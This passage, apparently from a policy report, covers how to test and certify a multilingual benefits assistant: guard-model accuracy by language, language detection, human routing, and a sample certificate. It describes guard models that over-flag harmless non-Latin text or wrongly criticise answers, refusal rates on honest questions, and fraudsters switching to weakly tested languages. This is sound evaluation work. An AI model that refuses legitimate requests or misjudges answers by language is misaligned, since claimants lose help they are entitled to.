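### Cost, experts, withdrawal and over-refusal

A national agency can pay for the 490 hours of reading that the full fraud test requires, but a small charity with a similar assistant may not be able to. A regulator could cut the cost by funding one confidential set of prompts in each language and letting accredited auditors use it for many deployers. Each deployer would still need a smaller set of prompts about its own service.

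Finding qualified readers takes time, even with funding. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a safety test in ten African languages but had native speakers check translations in only four, with 20 examples each. They applied the resulting quality threshold to the other six. For benefit fraud, an experienced interpreter with clear grading rules is probably enough, so a regulator could set a deadline for each language based on how many interpreters are available.

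If untested languages were banned, the agency could easily comply by deleting Somali and Tigrinya from the menu. Claimants would lose help, and the model might still answer questions in those languages. To keep withdrawal from becoming the cheapest option, the regulator could require a public agency to offer an interpreter whenever it withdraws a language. A private company usually has no duty to serve Oromo speakers, and for low-stakes uses a clear warning may be better than a ban.

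Pressure to block more harm can also produce more refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early version of a guard model that was trained on translations of harmful examples but not of harmless ones. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. A rule that limited only harmful replies would reward this kind of filter.

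The best rule depends on the property being tested. For refusing to help with fraud, the regulator should set the same minimum in every served language, because fraudsters can choose which language they use. Where the agency lacks evidence for a language, the regulator should make it restrict what the assistant does in that language. For accuracy, the regulator should set a minimum in every advertised language but allow smaller tests in languages with fewer users. In both cases, it should require disclosure, including the words "not tested" where they apply.

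### What the deployer must test itself

Even if the developer had tested in all 24 languages, it would have tested a different product from the agency's. So the agency has to test the assistant with its final system prompt, documents, guard models and tools.

The documents can cause errors that testing the model alone would miss. For a question in Tigrinya, the assistant might retrieve the wrong page of English guidance, or an old Tigrinya leaflet with last year's income limit. The tester should record which passage the assistant retrieved as well as whether the answer was right. If the logged-in version gains tools, the agency should test whether the assistant fills in the same form correctly from requests in Somali and in English.

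Instructions to a guard model also need testing. The Mozilla.ai experiment used 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered them, and three guard models judged each answer twice, once against a written policy in English and once against its Farsi translation. The verdicts should have stayed the same, since only the language of the policy had changed.

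One guard, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale on 22 to 32 of each model's 60 answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on 6 to 13 of the 60. The third guard, FlowJudge, made a large change at most twice, but this may reflect leniency more than reliability. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while the human grader gave them 3.55.

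A single researcher supplied the human grades, and only GPT-5-nano was run more than once, so random variation may explain some of Glider's changes. More runs wouldn't excuse the guards' other mistakes. Glider criticised an answer for terms that didn't appear in it, and guards declared legal information accurate though they couldn't look it up. The agency shouldn't rely on such a guard to catch a wrong income limit.

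### How accurate guard models are in each language

Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models on conversations that either followed or broke a written policy. Experts in six African countries supplied the underlying questions, language models wrote the policies and conversations, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The African-language scores cover ten languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu.

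| Guard model | Conversation and policy in English | African conversation, English policy | African conversation and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
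| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight models did worse in the African languages, and the exception, PolyGuard, had mediocre scores everywhere. Translating the policy helped DynaGuard but badly hurt the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, so the agency would have to try both versions. Translation errors may account for part of the drop. Before filtering, the policies translated into Igbo had an average quality score of 43%, compared with 92% for the conversations. The results are also averages over languages with very different amounts of data, from 435 test items in Swahili to 39 in Nyanja.

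Smaller gaps are possible. In *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard built for ten Indian languages scored only about one point lower in them than in English. But a good result on one test may not carry over to another. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard scored 84 on a set of parallel prompts in many languages but only 52 on toxic prompts that researchers collected in those languages. Several guards had few false alarms outside English because they flagged too little.

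*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested whether moderation systems could tell harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. This matters to the agency because a claimant who reports that her employer forged a payslip uses much the same words as a fraudster who wants a forged payslip. The systems did worse than a native speaker in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the 11 languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

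Even "English" is too broad a label. Lucas and colleagues report that 20 guard models averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other dialects. Training on dialect examples removed nearly all of the overall gap, but the models still missed more harmful content from six dialect communities.

Developers need less training data if they rely on similarities between languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained in 13 languages and intended for 100, but it still needs to be tested in the other 87. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe a guard for fewer languages in *LionGuard 2*. It is used within the Singapore government and supports English, Chinese, Malay and, in their words, "partial Tamil".

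The agency should measure its own guard's catch rate and false alarm rate separately in each language. Suppose the model alone gives harmful help with 4% of fraud requests in both French and Somali, and the guard catches 90% of those replies in French but only 40% in Somali. The finished assistant then fails on 0.4% of fraud requests in French and 2.4% in Somali. The Somali rate breaks the agency's 98% promise, even though the model alone is equally safe in both languages. The agency should also measure the failure rate of the model and guard together, because the guard may be worst at catching the requests that fool the model.

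### Detecting the language

The agency has to recognise an untested language before it can block the language, show a warning in it or find an interpreter. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language detectors on six collections of text. None had an F1 score above 75 on all six, even when scored only on the languages it was built to recognise.

Very short messages contain too little information to identify their language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters from their test because they considered the task meaningless at that length. A Somali speaker who answers "haa" (yes) has typed only three characters. Informal writing is also difficult to identify. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) found that one detector's score fell from 94 on professionally translated sentences to 59 on tweets.

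Languages are harder to identify when they are written in Latin letters instead of their own scripts, because the script no longer provides a clue. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best detectors were nearly 99% accurate on Indian languages in their own scripts but only about 80% accurate on romanised text. Better training data raised the F1 score on romanised text from 75 to 88. Testers also need text typed by people, because text romanised by software can overstate accuracy. The earlier detector was 96% accurate on sentences romanised by software that spelled each word the same way every time.

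Messages that mix languages are the hardest for language detectors to identify. When Ojo and colleagues required detectors to name both languages in a sentence, the best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and most results were close to zero. The detectors often identified one of the two, with a bias towards dominant languages such as English. A detector could therefore label a Tigrinya request as English because it contains the words "housing support".

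Asking a chat model to identify the language isn't reliable. On African languages, GPT-5 had an F1 score of about 67, compared with 91 for the best dedicated detector. The agency can identify the language more accurately by looking at the whole conversation and asking the user when the detector is unsure. This helps honest users, but a fraudster can choose English from the menu and then write in Oromo.

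### What to do in an untested language

The agency can block the language, warn the user, bring in a person, or let the assistant answer and monitor the results.

Blocking messages in untested languages suits the most dangerous functions, such as submitting forms, but it also blocks some messages in tested languages. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 are in Oromo, an untested language, and the rest are in tested languages. Its language detector catches 90% of the Oromo messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The agency therefore blocks 45 Oromo messages and 199 messages it meant to accept, which make up more than four in five of those blocked.

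A warning helps honest users but doesn't stop fraudsters. "Nobody has checked this assistant's answers in Oromo" is clearer than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. A person should translate the warning, and it should come with a way to reach an interpreter.

Sending every message in an untested language to a person is safest if the agency has enough staff. If it doesn't, it might automate simple sorting, such as deciding which benefit a message concerns. Vangala and Navya describe how to set the limit for automatic decisions in each language:

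1. Native speakers label, say, 100 Somali messages with the correct benefit.
2. For each message, the agency records 1 minus the probability that its sorting model gave to the correct benefit. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈(100 + 1) × 0.9⌉, the 91st, as the limit q.
4. For a new message, it keeps every benefit to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the system sorts the message. Otherwise, a person does.

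On average, at most 10% of all messages then get a wrong automatic label, provided that new messages resemble the labelled ones. Vangala and Navya tested the method on news articles in 16 languages. With one limit calculated from all languages together, the set of possible topics included the right one 90% of the time on average, but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. Of the automatic Somali labels, 79.5% were correct. A separate limit for Somali raised that figure to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%. An agency that received 300 Somali messages a week would have to plan for staff to handle about 129 of them instead of 29.

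The results for unfamiliar languages are a strong argument against using one limit for all languages. One system that sorted tweets into three categories had no Oromo or Tigrinya in its training data. With a shared limit, it still labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets automatically, and those labels were about as accurate as guessing. With separate limits for each language, it sent at least 95% of the tweets in each to a person.

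Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language. A sample of that size is affordable and large enough to check a 10% error limit for sorting, but too small to check the agency's 2% limit on help with fraud. The method also doesn't check free-text answers about benefits.

Letting an LLM's urgency ratings decide who reaches a person first is risky. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that a model's ratings changed substantially when researchers translated the same scenario, while human ratings were generally consistent. Two-thirds of the scenarios that the model rated "very low" in English became "low" in translation. If an agency ranked claimants by these ratings, a claimant's place in the queue could depend on her language.

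Letting the assistant answer and monitoring the results exposes users to errors before anyone finds them. That risk is reasonable for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about appeals. For most untested languages, the agency could have the assistant show human-translated pages, without writing new text, and offer an interpreter. The assistant might still show the wrong page, but it couldn't invent an income limit or draft a payslip.

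### When to test again

The certificate should lapse for all affected languages when the agency changes the model, system prompt, guard model or tools. New benefit rules should trigger a new accuracy test, and a new language or script should need its own tests before the certificate covers it. After a small change to the system prompt, 100 fraud requests per language would quickly reveal serious damage, but they would be too few to renew the certificate.

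The test also needs a fixed expiry date because developers may learn the prompts and people may start using the assistant differently. The Frontier Model Forum recommends regular updates for this reason.

Between tests, native speakers could check 50 random answers per language each month. If 90% of answers are normally correct, the agency could order a retest whenever 11 or more of the 50 are wrong. Across 24 languages, this would cause about three false alarms a year. If accuracy in Somali fell to 70%, the check would have a 92% chance of triggering a retest in the first month. If it fell to 80%, the chance would be only 42%, so the agency should also combine results from several months. In a language with fewer than 50 conversations a month, reviewers can read them all.

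Random samples will contain few fraud requests, so the agency should separately watch for signs of attack. If flagged fraud requests suddenly move from English to Tigrinya, someone may have found a weakness in how the system handles Tigrinya.

Incident reports can reveal harm that a transcript doesn't, such as a payment refused weeks after a wrong answer. The agency should record the language, script and product version for each report, and compare the number of reports with the number of conversations. A lack of complaints in Tigrinya proves little if the complaint form is in English. Interpreters and community groups should also be able to file reports. Respond Crisis Translation, for example, documents and appeals asylum denials caused by mistranslation, and is building a platform to track cases linked to AI (*Lost in AI mistranslation*).

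After a serious incident, the agency should repeat the request in its other languages, so that the certifier knows which ones to suspend.

### A certificate for the benefits assistant

A usable certificate has to specify the exact product, property, languages, and forms of writing that the auditor tested. It should give results for each language, known gaps, and an expiry date. It shouldn't reveal which uncertified language is easiest for fraudsters to exploit. The public version can list those languages as "not certified", while the regulator receives details of the failures and sets a deadline for repairs.

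The details in this example are invented. An auditor planned to send 615 fraud requests in each of seven languages and allowed up to four harmful replies per language. If the system stayed within that limit in every language, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 98% of its replies to such requests would be harmless in all seven languages.

| Item | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Certified claim | The assistant replies to at least 98% of fraud requests without facilitating the fraud, in each language listed in the results. |
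| Product | Open web chat only. The logged-in version is not certified. |
| Configuration | Model release of 14 December 2026, system prompt 7, guard model 3, guidance documents of 4 January 2027, no tools |
| Tests | An independent auditor ran them from 11 January to 12 February 2027. Native speakers wrote or corrected the prompts and read every reply. |
| Not certified | The other 17 languages on the menu and all languages not on it. The assistant shows human-translated pages where they exist and offers an interpreter. |
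| Known gaps | The auditor did not test Arabic dialects, Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters, or mixed languages. The language detector missed 8% of test messages in uncertified languages. |
| Expiry | 12 August 2027, or earlier if the agency changes the model, system prompt, guard model or tools |
| Incident reports | By phone or online in all 24 menu languages. The certifier can suspend a single language. |

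The results cover 615 fraud requests and 385 honest questions in each language. The auditor measured over-refusal and accuracy but did not certify them.

| Language | Harmful replies | Upper bound on failure rate | Honest questions refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (formal written) | 3 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 86% |
| English | 1 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 94% |
| French | 0 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 93% |
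| Hindi (Devanagari script) | 2 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 89% |
| Portuguese | 1 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 92% |
| Russian | 2 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 91% |
| Spanish | 1 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 93% |

Few claimants will read the whole certificate, so the start page should carry a short version for each language. The Arabic version could state that an auditor has tested how the assistant handles fraud requests and that about one in seven answers to honest questions was not correct. The Tigrinya version could state that nobody has certified the assistant in that language and give an interpreter's phone number.
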